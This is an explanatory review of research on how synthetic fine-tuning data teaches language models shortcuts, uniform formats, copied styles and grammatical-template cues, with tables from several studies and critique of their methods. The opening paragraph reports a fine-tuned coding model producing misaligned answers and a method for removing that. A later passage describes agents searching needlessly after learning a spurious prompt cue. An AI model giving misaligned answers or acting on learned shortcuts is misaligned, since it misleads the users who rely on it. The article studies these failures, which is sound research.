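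Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried to remove the unintended behavior. They fine-tuned a model in the usual way, found the main direction in which each adapted set of parameters had moved, and discarded the fine-tuned model. Then they fine-tuned again from the start, subtracting from every update the part along that direction. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, the misaligned answers disappeared and 98% of the task performance remained. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment fell about fivefold.

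The method assumes that the unwanted feature is nearly the same in every example, while the task varies. A persona fits this assumption well, and the results support the view that one shared change accounted for most of the harm. Word overlap may be a harder case, because matching words and understanding a passage often depend on the same parts of the text.

Existing abilities can also keep a model from learning a shortcut. Suppose a strong base model already answers the bridge questions from their meaning, assigning the right name a probability of 0.98. Its loss is about 0.02 nats, so learning the cue could barely reduce it. The same synthetic data could therefore teach a weak model the shortcut without harming a strong one.

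### A controlled test with a planted shortcut

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect directly using three artificial tasks, each with a true rule and a simpler shortcut. In the arithmetic task, the model must decide whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether a is at least 5. The other two tasks are stylised decisions about company finances and about cause and effect. In each training set of 2,000 examples, 70% of the labels follow the shortcut and 30% follow the true rule. All test labels follow the true rule.

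The proposed method, SART, compares the update each training example would cause with the update that would improve results on a separate validation set. It gives less weight to examples whose updates point in a different direction, or whose effect comes mostly from the final answer instead of the reasoning before it. It then removes some of the suspect parts of the remaining updates. The table gives average accuracy over the three tasks.

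| Method | Shortcut agrees with the answer | Shortcut conflicts with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Data filtering | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| SART | 92.5% | 87.9% |

Plain SFT did worst in the arithmetic task, with 3.2% accuracy on the conflicting examples. Data filtering removed the examples on which the model was more than 90% confident after an initial period of training, which is a crude way to catch examples that a shortcut solves. With filtering, accuracy on the conflicting examples reached 68.4% in the finance task but only 26.6% in arithmetic.

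Some of the experiment's training labels are wrong. When a = 7 and b = 1, the sum is 8, so the true answer is "no", but a training label that follows the shortcut is "yes". A model that fits the majority of such labels will fail the test, because the data taught it the wrong answer. In the bridge example, every label is right, so the 5% of questions on which the cue misleads all reward using the skill. SART also has 500 validation examples per task that follow the true rule, which an ordinary developer may lack.

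Some of the figures also need caution. A model that followed the shortcut perfectly would score 100% where shortcut and answer agree, yet the model trained with plain SFT scored 68.8%. Either it learned the shortcut badly, or that column covers a wider mix of examples than the description suggests. In the paper's search over settings, SART scores 87.6% and 74.2% with what appear to be the same settings as in the main result. The experiment clearly shows that a planted rule can take over a small model, in this case one with 3.2 million parameters, but it gives little evidence of how large the effect would be in a large pretrained model.

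There is also no obvious threshold at which a cue becomes dangerous. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) varied how often a tag in the prompt accompanied tasks that called for a search tool. Agents searched needlessly on mathematics problems when the share was 80% or more, but mostly did not at 70% or less. The experiment used reinforcement learning, so these figures may not hold for SFT, and they may differ between cues even in reinforcement learning.

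### Training on responses the model finds likely

If the largest updates come from unexpected tokens, a developer could avoid many large updates by choosing responses that already have a high probability under the base model. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) did this in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, using a method called GRAPE. For each instruction, they collected responses from several sources and kept the one with the highest probability under the base model. They then fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way.

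In the first experiment, six models wrote extra responses to about 80,800 instructions in mathematics, coding and logic, and the team kept those with valid answers. GRAPE raised average scores by 3.6 to 11.6 points over training on the dataset's original responses, depending on the base model. It also beat training only on responses from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest of the six, with an average of 41.5 against 38.8 when the base model was Llama 3.1 8B.

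The second experiment used existing responses to 350,400 instructions from two open post-training collections, and it included a useful control. The team also trained on a random response to each instruction and on the least likely one. (The results table labels the least likely set "Highest", apparently by mistake.)

| Base model | Likeliest response | Random response | Least likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
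| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9 | 28.1 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.6 | 46.1 | 42.6 |

The order is the same for all three models, as the account predicts, but the gains were uneven. For Llama, GRAPE beat random responses by about four points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by only about one on MMLU. Likely responses may also be shorter or more conventional than unlikely ones, so probability may not be the only thing that changed.

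The most relevant shifted test is GSM-Plus, a set of harder, altered versions of GSM8K problems. In the first experiment, GRAPE beat the original responses on GSM-Plus by 2.9 to 4.6 points when the models reasoned in words. Zhang and colleagues did not report scores on the unaltered problems alongside these, so the gain could come from better mathematics in general, with no change in how much the alterations lower scores.

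GRAPE also leaves the questions unchanged, so it cannot remove a cue that lies in the relation between question and passage. If word overlap points to Clara Voss, it does so whether the response is "Clara Voss" or "The engineer was Clara Voss". Choosing the more likely wording may prevent some needless changes to the model's style, which matters for copied writing habits.

High likelihood isn't sufficient, because a text's average probability under a model evidently misses something about whether the text suits that model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model, then trained a fresh copy of its base on solutions the fine-tuned model wrote. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 this way, against 36.8 with the original data. They attributed the lower average to a loss of diversity. Alemohammad and colleagues found two sets of synthetic text, one from Qwen itself and one from LLaMA, to which Qwen2.5-0.5B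 assigned almost the same likelihood. Only the Qwen text improved the model's reasoning.

### Giving tokens different weights

Developers can also keep the responses and change how much each token counts. The simplest recent method is Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, p, as *PriFT* (2026) explains. This weighting changes the size of the gradient on the token's logit from 1 − p to p(1 − p). For a token with a probability of 0.05, it falls from 0.95 to about 0.05, so an unlikely token no longer dominates the update. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) notes that focal loss instead favours unlikely tokens.

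DFT could make a model rely more on a shortcut. In the bridge example, a model that relies on the cue gives the right name a probability of only 0.05 when the cue misleads. DFT therefore cuts the influence of those questions by 95%, even though they are the ones that could correct the model. Questions that agree with the cue keep nearly all their influence and keep pushing the model towards it. This effect follows from the arithmetic of a simplified case, and none of the studies discussed here measured it. The example does show that protecting a model from surprising tokens is a different aim from protecting it from shortcuts.

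Li and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory identify a more general limit, which is that weights of zero or more can shrink or enlarge the push towards a token but cannot reverse it. Their alternative, SCALE, first completes ordinary SFT and then learns how strongly to apply the resulting changes at each token, including in reverse. It chooses the strengths that make the model's predictions more certain. Its average scores in mathematics were 1.9 to 6.1 points above DFT's. By the team's analysis, however, greater certainty helps only when the model already leans towards the right answer, and hurts when it leans towards the wrong one. A model that relies on a shortcut leans towards the wrong answer on the questions in a cue-conflict test.

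CIG-SFT, which Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *What Should SFT Learn?*, weights tokens by how much the task helps to predict them. A frozen copy of the base model computes each token's probability twice, once with the instruction and once without it. The earlier tokens of the response stay in place both times. The score is the share of the token's surprise that the instruction removes:

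> c = (log p_with − log p_without) / (−log p_without), limited to the range from 0 to 1

In the response "The engineer was Clara Voss", to use invented probabilities, "Clara" might have a probability of 0.001 without the passage and question and 0.5 with them, which gives a score of 0.90. For "was", a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a score of 0.26. A second formula combines the score with the current model's probability. At the study's standard setting, and if the current model still gives the same probabilities as the frozen copy, "Clara" receives a weight of about 0.91 and "was" about 0.46.

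Gu and colleagues trained two mathematics models on 30,000 worked solutions and a coding model on 10,000 examples. Each score below is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

| Model and test | Before training | Plain SFT | DFT | CIG-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six mathematics tests | 16.5 | 13.8 | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics tests | 17.2 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 38.5 |
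| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 39.4 | 53.0 | 68.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 11.7 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, six coding tests | 30.9 | 32.8 | 34.2 | 35.4 |

Plain SFT improved the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500 but made it worse on the much harder AIME competition, while CIG-SFT improved it on both. The information score contributed to this, since removing it lowered the smaller model's average from 31.5 to 21.9. CIG-SFT needed little data, reaching 28.9 with 1,000 examples. This is easier to explain if the models could already do much of the mathematics and training made that ability more reliable.

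Whether CIG-SFT discourages shortcuts is less clear. The instruction for a bridge question includes both the passage and the question, so it contains the overlapping words as well as the meaning. A base model gives "Clara" a high score whether it finds the name by matching words or by using the sentence's meaning. The method gives less weight to tokens that follow from the form of the answer, but it cannot distinguish a good use of the instruction from a bad one.

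AIME and the other competition sets vary the difficulty and type of problem, but they don't include problems where a known cue points to a wrong answer, so they also can't settle whether the models rely on such cues. All three models come from the Qwen family. Alemohammad and colleagues found that training on a model's own text brought out mathematical ability in Qwen models but not in LLaMA, so the improvements from CIG-SFT may be smaller in models that gained less of this ability in pretraining.

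## Uniform format and copied style

The SFT loss counts every token of a response, including headings, list markers and stock phrases. If every answer in a dataset opens by restating the question, continues with a list and closes with a summary, a model lowers its loss by learning that layout along with the facts. The layout is easier to learn than the facts because it recurs in thousands of examples, whereas Clara Voss's name may occur in a handful. The habit is a problem only when users want a different kind of answer. For example, someone who asks who designed the steel Orrin Bridge and wants only a surname may get three paragraphs.

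Generated text tends to be uniform even when the developer prescribes no layout. *EPSVec* (2026) compared movie reviews by people with reviews by instruction-tuned models and found far fewer distinct openings in the generated ones. A model used as a judge still rated the generated reviews higher for quality. The generated reviews were also easier for a classifier trained on real reviews to label as positive or negative, since people more often mix praise with complaint. Filtering synthetic data by such quality scores could therefore make the dataset even more uniform.

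Style can also become a surface cue for the right answer. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise what a chatbot's user wants, such as to change a booking. A language model wrote all the training dialogues from short definitions of these intents. Varying the simulated users' style, with slang, bare keywords or blunt commands, helped the classifiers more than varying the topics did. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues believe the variety kept the classifiers from associating a style with an intent. That is plausible, but the varied dialogues may also have helped because they look more like what real users write.

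### Synthetic questions before instruction tuning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Flaws*, gave an early account of pattern overfitting in a general language model. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on a trillion tokens. They used GPT-4 to write question-answer pairs on mathematics, coding and general knowledge from web pages, books and other texts. They then pretrained the model on another 300 billion tokens, 2% of which (about 6 billion) came from these pairs. Finally, they instruction-tuned both the original model and the extended one on the same instructions, most of which came from GPT-4 and human contributors.

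The synthetic pairs seemed to help at first, as the base model's average across six tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics rose from 25.47 to 32.74. After instruction tuning, however, the extended model was worse at following instructions. FollowBench gives models instructions with added constraints. Its hard score, which credits a response only if it meets all the constraints, fell from 27.58 to 24.00, and its soft score, which credits each constraint separately, fell from 39.95 to 38.29. On MT-Bench, where a model grades conversations out of ten, the score fell slightly, from 5.45 to 5.39.

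The table also includes two attempts at repair, both of which started from the extended model.

| Pretraining | Average before tuning | GSM8K before tuning | GSM8K after tuning | FollowBench hard score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.47 | 15.09 | 14.33 | 27.58 | 5.45 |
| Extended with 2% synthetic pairs | 32.74 | 16.60 | 22.21 | 24.00 | 5.39 |
| Repair: 300 billion more tokens of ordinary text | 31.42 | 13.42 | 22.37 | 25.22 | 5.43 |
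| Repair: unlearning | 32.28 | 11.45 | 21.99 | 27.87 | 5.85 |

A second experiment gave a similar result with synthetic data consisting of worked solutions to GSM8K problems by several models, which made up 2% of the 40 billion training tokens. After instruction tuning on OpenHermes-2.5, a mainly synthetic collection, the GSM8K score was higher with the solutions than without them (43.06 compared with 34.27). However, the hard score on FollowBench was lower (25.13 compared with 27.27), as was the MT-Bench score (5.61 compared with 5.76).

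### The evidence for pattern overfitting

Chen and colleagues blame the uniform format of the pairs. They counted tokens in 2,000 samples each of the synthetic and ordinary text. The synthetic counts had several small peaks, which came from words such as "question", "answer" and "summary". This confirms that the data had a recurring layout, but almost any collection of questions and answers would produce such peaks, including one people wrote.

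Their other evidence is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, it is the exponential of the average loss per token:

> perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.5, its perplexity on that text is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. At a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 20. Chen and colleagues computed the perplexity of 2,000 samples from each of two instruction datasets, before and after training the base model on the synthetic pairs. After training, the values had shifted and were less spread out, which they took as a sign that the model had overfitted to patterns in the synthetic data and become less able to handle varied text.

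The narrowing could have a more innocent explanation, because both instruction datasets contain a lot of model-written text. A model just trained on 6 billion tokens from GPT-4 should predict such text more evenly, whether or not it has become worse at anything else. A similar narrowing on varied human writing would be stronger evidence of overfitting. So would a count of the FollowBench failures in which the model fell back on a question-answer layout, because that would connect the format with the mistakes.

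The main comparison has another weakness. The extended model trained on 300 billion more tokens than the original, so longer training alone could explain some of the differences between them. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this with two shorter runs of 40 billion tokens. The benchmark average reached 28.66 with ordinary text alone and 31.07 with 2% synthetic pairs, so the pairs did contribute to the gain. However, the team did not report instruction-following scores for these two models, which would have shown whether the pairs also caused the loss. In the first repair attempt, another 300 billion tokens of ordinary text raised the hard score slightly, which is indirect evidence against the idea that any long extension of pretraining damages instruction following.

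The harm is also modest. A drop of 0.06 on a ten-point scale could easily be noise, and the larger drop on FollowBench comes from a single small model. The synthetic pairs were added before instruction tuning, so the experiment tests how pretraining affects what a model later learns from instructions, and gives only indirect evidence about the effect of uniform instruction pairs.

### Unlearning the pattern

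The second repair trained the extended model to become worse at predicting the synthetic pairs while staying close to its old behaviour on other text. Its loss has three terms:

> L = 0.01 × L_forget + L_replay + L_divergence

The forgetting term adds −log(1 − p) for each token of the synthetic text, where p is the probability the model gives the token. A token with probability 0.95 adds 3.00 and one with probability 0.05 adds only 0.05, so the model lowers this loss by making the synthetic text less likely. The loss pushes the token's logit down with a strength of p, so the push fades as the model forgets.

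Gradient ascent, an older unlearning method, reverses the sign of the ordinary loss. It pushes the token's logit down with a strength of 1 − p, so the push gets stronger as the token gets less likely, and the loss has no lower limit. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, gradient ascent cut the base model's average from 32.74 to 19.82, while with the bounded term the average was 32.28.

The replay term is the ordinary next-token loss on non-synthetic text from the earlier training, which keeps the model in practice at predicting it. The divergence penalty covers the same replayed text. At each position, it compares the probabilities from before unlearning with the current ones over every token v in the vocabulary:

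> KL = Σᵥ p_before(v) × log [p_before(v) / p_now(v)]

The penalty is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. A model could satisfy the replay term by predicting the correct next tokens while its other predictions drifted, and the penalty discourages that drift.

Unlearning used only 1 billion tokens of the synthetic pairs, yet it brought the hard score on FollowBench back to 27.87. It also lowered the base model's score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, from 16.60 to 11.45, which was below its score before it had seen any synthetic pairs. Instruction tuning removed most of this gap, and the tuned model scored 21.99 with unlearning and 22.21 without it. In the experiment with worked solutions, unlearning restored the FollowBench hard score to 27.26 and lowered the GSM8K score from 43.06 to 42.00.

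The recovery doesn't establish that the format caused the damage, because the forgetting term lowers the probability of every token in the pairs, whether it belongs to the layout, the wording or the facts. The MT-Bench score also rose to 5.85, above the 5.45 of the model that had never seen the pairs, so unlearning apparently did more than undo the damage.

### Imitating a stronger model

A copied style can also make a model look better than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The answers came from conversations people had posted online, an existing research dataset, and public chat servers. The largest training set had 150 million tokens.

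To measure the imitation, they compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. Because ChatGPT's answers vary, they also compared two sets of its answers with each other to get a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect.

| Feature of the answers | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
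| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia subjects, imitation training was followed by a drop in accuracy from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model. ChatGPT scored 31%. In one example from the study, the imitation model was asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. It gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

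Some of the decline may be due to answer format. On Natural Questions, an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference of a few words, and a model that has learned to write like a chat assistant may put the right answer inside a full sentence. Gudibande and colleagues suspected this kind of conflict between the conversational training data and the benchmarks.

They also had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, starting from ten real ones. Training on these raised the two LLaMA models' scores to 22% and 27%. They saw this as evidence that imitating one narrow ability works much better than imitating a whole assistant. However, the short answers also match the format that scores well on the test, so the improvement could come from new knowledge, a better fit to the format, or both.

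Imitation also kept the models on task, which their base versions often failed to do, and made their text less toxic because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT does. The study's broader negative conclusions about imitation apply to early base models much weaker than ChatGPT and fairly small amounts of data. Its finding about evaluation is likely to hold for longer. The crowd workers had no special expertise and could miss errors in a confident answer, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs.

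### Long answers and invented facts

Ghosh and colleagues looked for a more direct connection between copied style and factual errors. They distinguished tone imitation, in which a model copies words from its tuning data, from style imitation, in which it copies broader features such as length and level of detail.

For each token in a tuned model's answer, researchers checked how highly the base model ranked that token after the same preceding text. They called a token shifted if it was not among the base model's top three choices. With LoRA, most shifted tokens were stylistic words such as "typically" or sentence openers such as "However". With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters, tokens of every kind shifted, including those that carry facts.

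In the fully fine-tuned model, about 81% of the words that began with a shifted token also appeared in the tuning data. Ghosh and colleagues took this as a sign of borrowing and possibly of overfitting. But Alpaca's 52,000 pairs, the data used for tuning, would contain most common English words anyway. The percentage would be more informative alongside the corresponding figure for words that began with an unshifted token.

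Their work on length is more persuasive. They fine-tuned a LLaMA-2 model on LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with long, thorough answers, many of them from online forums. The model learned to write at length even on subjects it knew little about, and its answers often began correctly but went on to include made-up claims. When someone asked for an easy explanation of probability, it gave a long list that included a made-up formula for the expected return on an investment.

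The team then had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's answers and trained the model again. The new model scored higher for factuality and helpfulness, although its answers had less depth. It answered the request about probability in just three sentences, which contained no invented formula but would not have taught anyone much about the subject. Part of the improvement may come simply from the model saying less, since shorter answers leave fewer opportunities for error.

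Some of the invented material appeared to come from the tuning data rather than from padding. Four experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the models' answers, then searched the tuning data for examples that could have supplied them. One model, asked to name the largest and shortest words in English, seemed to have drawn on training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. The experts traced 87% of 1,000 marked phrases to a related training example with full fine-tuning, compared with 13.9% of 500 with LoRA.

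That is a large difference, but it rests on the experts' judgement about what caused each error. They also reworded some questions to avoid the concept apparently copied into the answer, which sometimes produced a correct answer. A stronger test would be to remove the suspected example, retrain the model and check whether the error disappears.

LIMA and Dolly, the other dataset in this part of the study, are both largely human-written, so copying length and phrases is an effect of fine-tuning in general, not only of synthetic data. GPT-4's shortened answers even made the model more accurate, so synthetic data helped correct the problem. The particular risk of using a single generator is that its patterns appear throughout the dataset, and adding more of its examples repeats them.

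LoRA looks like the safer choice in these experiments. Models trained with LoRA on only 1,000 examples scored higher for factuality and usefulness than models fully fine-tuned on as many as 326,000. Ghosh and colleagues limit this conclusion to general-purpose instruction data, because datasets designed to teach a specific ability, such as step-by-step mathematics, may behave differently.

### Repeated rounds of synthetic training

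Narrow patterns could build up when each new model learns from text that earlier models wrote. This can lead to model collapse, a loss of quality and variety. Shumailov and colleagues found that rare kinds of text disappeared first. Later studies found that keeping the original human data in the training set can limit the damage, and *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that careful selection of synthetic data can even turn the loss into a gain.

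*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to individual skills in five instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote new instructions, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini checked or corrected the answers, and the team added 500 examples to a growing dataset that still contained all the human data. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the whole dataset.

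Overall scores barely changed. After five rounds with instructions modelled on a few examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 77.97% on GSM8K, against 78.32% at the start and 79.98% after training on the human data alone. But the gap between its estimated strong and weak skills widened. The model improved at problems about data and money, which it already handled well, and got worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. On other subjects too, strong skills tended to improve while weak ones stagnated or declined. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model left to choose its own questions mostly writes ones it can already answer.

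How much the skills diverged is uncertain because of the way the team estimated them. A language model first labelled each problem with the skills it requires. A method from educational testing, called DINA, then inferred which skills the tested model had. Its formula for the probability of a correct answer is

> P(correct) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

Here η is 1 if the model has every skill the problem needs and 0 if it lacks any of them. The slip rate s and guess rate g were both fixed at 0.1, so a model with all the skills should be right 90% of the time, and any other model 10% of the time.

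These fixed rates can make a small change look dramatic. Suppose 20 problems test only algebra. Each correct answer multiplies by nine the odds that the model has mastered algebra, and each mistake divides them by nine. If the odds start even, 11 correct answers give a mastery estimate of about 99%, while 9 give about 1%. Real problems often need several skills, which complicates the arithmetic, but two changed answers could still move a skill's rating from strong to weak. Luo and colleagues call the estimates a heuristic, and no expert checked the skill labels.

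The benchmark results do not depend on those estimates. For all five models, two generic methods of writing synthetic instructions produced slightly higher average scores than the starting model, but lower ones than the human data alone. Every method included the same human data, so the added synthetic examples apparently did slightly more harm than good.

Luo and colleagues' own method, KITE, generates questions about the weak skills and gives unlikely words a better chance of being sampled. The model then answers each candidate question ten times, and KITE keeps the questions on which plausible answers disagree moderately. KITE's averages were 0.7 to 1.0 points above those from human data alone. The gains were clearest on GSM8K and within the noise on GPQA. Without the step that targets weak skills, the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 45.2% to 43.2%, about where it had started.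 The team did not measure the individual skills again after KITE, so it is unclear whether the weak ones caught up.

Perplexity is another measure of the narrowing. Luo and colleagues turned Wikipedia text into instruction data and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write more of it. Ordinary sampling produced mostly low-perplexity text, even at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random. Perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose steadily over five rounds of training on the high-temperature text. With KITE's sampling, the generated text was more varied and perplexity on real text stayed stable. The perplexity evidence in *Unveiling the Flaws* lacked this comparison with human writing, although the comparison here concerns repeated training on a model's own output.

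Copied habits of tone do not usually grow stronger over repeated rounds of fine-tuning. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or an effusive, mystical tone, then repeatedly fine-tuned fresh copies of the initial model on the previous model's answers. Most traits stayed about the same or faded. With enough data, one trait lasted for at least 20 rounds without getting stronger. When the first model had learned superstitious optimism from 24 examples, the trait grew stronger and the answers degenerated into strings of lucky emojis, but with 26 examples it almost vanished by the sixth round.

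Restarting from the initial model in each round may be an important safeguard. Roe and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one response over another. Traits reliably grew stronger when they kept training the same model and always preferred its most recent answers, but this mostly stopped when they went back to the initial model each time. Luo and colleagues also restarted from the same model in every round, so their results may understate what happens when a developer keeps tuning one model on its own output.

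## Sentence templates and word overlap

Besides copying a layout, models can pick up regularities of wording that change which answer they give. Researchers have examined two of these closely: a sentence's grammatical pattern, which models can come to associate with a topic, and the share of words that two sentences have in common. Fine-tuned models clearly learned to associate grammatical patterns with topics, but synthetic data did not consistently worsen a known word-overlap shortcut.

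### Patterns tied to a topic

A syntactic template is a recurring sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and "When is Easter celebrated?" share one (adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle), although they are about different things. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) describes how to find them. A program tags every word in a collection with its part of speech, then looks for sequences of four to eight tags that recur at least a certain number of times, depending on the size of the collection. In a set of film reviews, the researchers kept the 100 most common sequences, and the rarest of these occurred four times.

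Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call a template spuriously predictive when it is much more frequent within one topic than in the dataset as a whole:

> P(template | topic) ≫ P(template)

Suppose that 8% of the questions in a dataset are about countries, and that a pattern appears in 60% of those questions but only 5% of all questions. Then 96% of the questions with the pattern are about countries. A model that recognises the pattern can predict the topic with near certainty without using the content words.

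This cue is more likely to arise when a developer merges sources that each have their own style, or inserts the examples for each task into a different set of fixed sentences. If a generator phrases its questions about bridges, kidneys and tenancy law in the same way, the wording carries no information about the topic.

### One sentence pattern for each kind of fact

To test whether models learn such associations, Shaib and colleagues built a training set in which the correlation was perfect, with a single syntactic template for each kind of fact. The facts came from Wikipedia, and each linked a subject to an object, such as Paris to France. The set had 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects and covered 17 kinds of fact, such as a place's country or a person's occupation. The researchers wrote two sentences for each template, had Claude Sonnet write the rest, and checked and corrected its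 work.

Every sentence stated only that the subject and object were related, because a phrase such as "is located in" would have revealed that the sentence was about geography. The trained model then had to supply the object. The table shows the five versions of the country prompt, with Paris as the subject.

| Version | Change from the training sentence | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
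| Synonym | Similar words, same pattern | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
| Antonym | Opposed words, same pattern | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
| Disfluent | Random words, same pattern | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |
| Paraphrase | Same meaning, new pattern | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … |

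The researchers also swapped templates between topics. For example, they put Paris in a template used only for genres during training, and still counted "France" as the right answer. They call a prompt in-domain when its template matches the kind of fact, and cross-domain when the template comes from another kind of fact.

The team fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of the OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned versions.

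| Size and template | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, in-domain | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1B, cross-domain | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B, in-domain | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B, cross-domain | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B, in-domain | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 13B, cross-domain | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

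With the exact wording, swapping the template cut accuracy roughly in half, by an average of 51 percentage points across all six models. The drop was no smaller for the largest models than for the smallest. Memorising whole training sentences would not explain this, because replacing words with synonyms made almost no difference to accuracy as long as the template stayed with its own topic. Accuracy on in-domain paraphrases did improve with model size, from 0.53 to 0.84.

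### Why the models lost accuracy

The experiment shows that the models linked wording to kinds of fact. It is weaker evidence that this link overrode the meaning of the prompts, because the prompts were so vague. Paris could have a "fundamental association" with France, Europe or the Seine, for example. Apart from the subject, only the template of a training sentence indicated which kind of fact to supply, so using it would have helped a model predict the right one.

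Some of the errors Shaib and colleagues list fit this explanation. When they put Catalonia in the template for facts about what kind of thing a subject is, the model answered "province" instead of "Spain". For the French department of Tarn-et-Garonne in the same template, it answered "river" instead of "France". "River" is wrong however the prompt is read, but both answers are the kind that this template had required in training.

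A proper cue-conflict test would need prompts whose meaning settles the answer, such as "Paris lies in the country of", written in a pattern that training had tied to another topic. The study has no comparison model trained on the same facts with the templates shuffled among the topics, which would show how well a model can do on vague prompts when the template gives no information about the topic.

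The results also leave some doubt about whether grammar was the cue. The disfluent prompts kept the sequence of parts of speech, but in-domain accuracy on them was only 7% to 28% across the six models. Correct answers to such prompts were therefore the exception in the controlled experiment, although the paper opens with a model answering "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", and Zewe wrote in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, an article for MIT News, that models often gave the correct answer even to complete nonsense.

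Familiar small words may explain the high scores on antonyms more simply than grammar does. In the country prompt, nine words follow "Paris". The antonym version keeps four of them ("is", "to", "a" and "with"), whereas the disfluent version keeps only "to". The antonym version also isn't clearly opposite in meaning, since lacking a superficial detachment is close to being connected. Other antonym prompts do reverse the meaning, including one in which the subject "rarely connects to" the object.

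Shaib and colleagues also suggest that models may rely more on syntax when the meaning is less clear. They cite the instruction-tuned 13B model, where swapping templates lowered the score by 37 points with antonyms and 51 with synonyms. But a model that relied more on the template should lose more from the swap, and this one lost less with antonyms. The base version lost almost the same amount in both cases (49 and 50 points).

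### Tests on released models

The next experiment tested for the same association in models other developers had already trained. It used tasks from FlanV2, an instruction dataset that inserts examples from existing tasks into fixed templates. Each task has its own templates, so the dataset's design creates the correlation. In Sentiment140, the model classifies a short message as positive, negative or neutral, and in E-SNLI it identifies how two sentences are related. OLMo-2-7B was the only tested model the team could confirm had trained on both.

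For a released model, researchers often cannot tell which templates went with which inputs in training, so Shaib and colleagues inferred the pairings from the model's answers. They combined each input with every template in its exact wording and counted a combination as in-domain if the model answered correctly. If the model answered the same input wrongly with another template, they counted that combination as cross-domain. They left out inputs that the model answered correctly with every template. Then they tested both groups with the other wordings. The table gives accuracy with synonyms.

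| Model | Sentiment140, in-domain | Sentiment140, cross-domain | E-SNLI, in-domain | E-SNLI, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

OLMo-2-7B and both GPT-4o models also did worse with cross-domain synonyms on two further tasks. The largest of these drops was GPT-4o's, from 0.81 to 0.38 on Newsroom, a summarisation task.

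Sorting the prompts this way could produce such gaps by itself. The in-domain group contains the prompts the model has just answered correctly, and the cross-domain group contains those it has just answered incorrectly. Replacing a few words with synonyms barely changes a prompt, so the model will tend to succeed or fail as it did the first time, whatever the reason for that first result.

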